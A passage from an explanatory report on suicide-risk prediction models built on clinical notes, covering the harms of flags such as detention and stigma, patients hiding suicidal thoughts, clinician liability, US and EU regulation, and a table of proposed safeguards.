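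### What can follow a flag

The most serious fear is that a risk score will lead to police coming to a patient's home or to detention in hospital. This is plausible, because Wiest and colleagues suggest that language models could give early warning of a need for involuntary admission, restraint or forced medication.

There is good evidence that detention can harm people whose need for it is doubtful. In *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy studied people in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whom some doctors would have hospitalised against their will and others would not. For this group, involuntary hospitalisation nearly doubled the chance of dying by suicide or overdose in the next three months, and also the chance of being charged with a violent crime. A risk score is most likely to change the decision for these patients, and most of the people flagged would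 not have died by suicide even without intervention.

Nobody has shown that suicide scores cause such detentions, and in the evaluation of REACH VET, flagged patients had slightly fewer psychiatric admissions than expected. But that programme offers extra help, and a hospital that used scores to decide on detention could get very different results.

Labelling a patient "high suicide risk" may stigmatise them. *Words Matter* cites experiments in which clinicians who read stigmatising descriptions had more negative attitudes towards the patient, but it is unknown whether this label has the same effect. The label could also outlast the danger, because REACH VET's forecast covers only 30 days and VA staff have to record their contact with each flagged veteran.

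A call could also damage trust, or build it. David Shulkin, who led the VA when REACH VET began, told Government Executive that he had heard of veterans asking how the caller knew this was the worst time of their lives. The story is encouraging, but it is second-hand, comes from the programme's champion, and may leave out veterans who resented the call and just hung up.

### If patients know their notes are scored

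Some patients already hide suicidal thoughts because they fear the consequences of disclosing them. In *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2020), Blanchard and Farber asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden such thoughts from their therapist. Seventy percent feared practical consequences, above all involuntary hospitalisation. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if that threat were reduced or controlled.

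These clients were afraid of how a therapist would react, not of being scored by a program. But if scoring increases that fear, patients will deny suicidal thoughts more often, their notes will record those denials, and scores could fall for some of the people in most danger. A patient who knows that a high score leads only to a friendly call might instead talk more freely.

Clinicians might change their behaviour too. A clinician worried about blame could write "denies suicidal thoughts" after every visit, or record every faint concern so that nobody can say she missed it. Either habit would make the notes less useful. In *Before the Labels*, Garg, Rao and colleagues (2026) point out that notes already reflect risk management, and cite research showing that clinicians sometimes ask about suicide in ways that may invite a denial.

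No forecasting model based on notes seems to be in routine use, so nobody has compared how people speak and write before and after one is introduced. A health service that introduces a model should collect that evidence from the start, for example by comparing clinicians' notes with anonymous questionnaires.

### Who is responsible?

Under American malpractice law, the question is generally whether a clinician did what a reasonable colleague would have done. When a model flags a patient, that probably means reviewing the reasons, talking to the patient, and recording the decision. It doesn't mean admitting everyone with a high score. The awkward cases are like the 58 Vanderbilt visits where a clinician clicked to assess the patient's risk but reviewers found no written assessment. If one of those patients had died, a lawyer would have had a record that the clinician was warned and agreed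 to assess the patient.

The lack of a flag is a weak defence, because REACH VET misses about 98% of suicides. A clinician whose patient talks about dying has the same duty whatever the patient's score.

The health service has duties that an individual clinician cannot meet. Some VA coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to pursue veterans who didn't respond. A service that creates thousands of flags without enough staff to follow them up bears much of the blame when one is missed. The law partly reflects this at the VA, where families generally sue the federal government rather than the clinician.

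Patients should normally hear about a flag from a person, because finding it alone in their online notes would be much worse than getting a phone call. According to Miller, VA staff have no script but say something like "you've been identified as being at elevated risk for suicide", then offer help. Keeping the flag secret would be difficult anyway, because the 21st Century Cures Act lets American patients read their notes online, as *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* explains.

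The same act exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One requirement is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. In 2022 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took the view that a risk score for a specific condition fell outside the exemption. It relaxed its guidance in January 2026, but the independent-review requirement is in the statute. Software could meet that requirement fairly easily by displaying a worrying sentence from a note, but not by giving a score computed from hundreds of averaged numbers. A language model's written reasons would meet it only if they were the real basis for the score.

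In the European Union, software that predicts illness or guides treatment usually counts as a medical device, and most such software needs approval from an outside body. Needing that approval also makes it "high-risk" under the AI Act, which adds duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Those duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and to 2 December 2027 for a separate list that includes systems for triaging emergency patients.

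Hospitals that build software for their own use can avoid much of the device approval process under certain conditions. It is less clear whether a model like GGzE's would then count as high-risk under the AI Act.

### Safeguards

Researchers have proposed some of the safeguards below, and others follow from how the harm arises.

| Harm | Safeguard | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Use of notes without consent | Tell patients in advance and let them opt out | The model learns less about the kinds of people who opt out |
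| Recognisable stories in notes | Run models locally, restrict access and drop words found in few patients' notes | Authorised staff can still misuse the data |
| Missed patients in some groups | Check accuracy by race and sex before use | Many groups are too small to check |
| Stigmatising wording | Compare scores for harsh and neutral versions of the same note | Known fixes work only partly |
| Detention | Use scores only to offer extra help | A worried clinician may still overreact |
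| A lasting label | Remove the flag when the forecast period ends | Copies survive in older notes |
| Patients hiding their thoughts | Explain what will and won't happen after a disclosure | Nobody has tested whether this helps |
| Unanswered flags | Name the person who must respond, and set a deadline | This requires enough staff |

Checking accuracy by group has the best track record. Coley said in *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (Psychiatric News, 2021) that health systems should pause before using a model that fails such a check. Kaiser Permanente checked the suicide-attempt model it was using in Washington State and found no racial or ethnic disparities.

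Even the VA may have too few suicide deaths to show whether a model works equally well for different groups. Dimambro's sample covers two years of suicides nationwide, but only 154 of the people with usable notes were Black and 119 were women. If a model flagged half of each group, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points for Black patients and 9 for women. Most hospitals would have to pool their results with others for years to match that precision.

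If a model works poorly for one group of patients, developers can retrain it for that group. Meerwijk and colleagues did this for veterans involved with the criminal justice system, who have one of the highest suicide rates among VA patients. The retrained model correctly flagged about five more patients a month because it predicted more suicide attempts, but it did not predict any more deaths.
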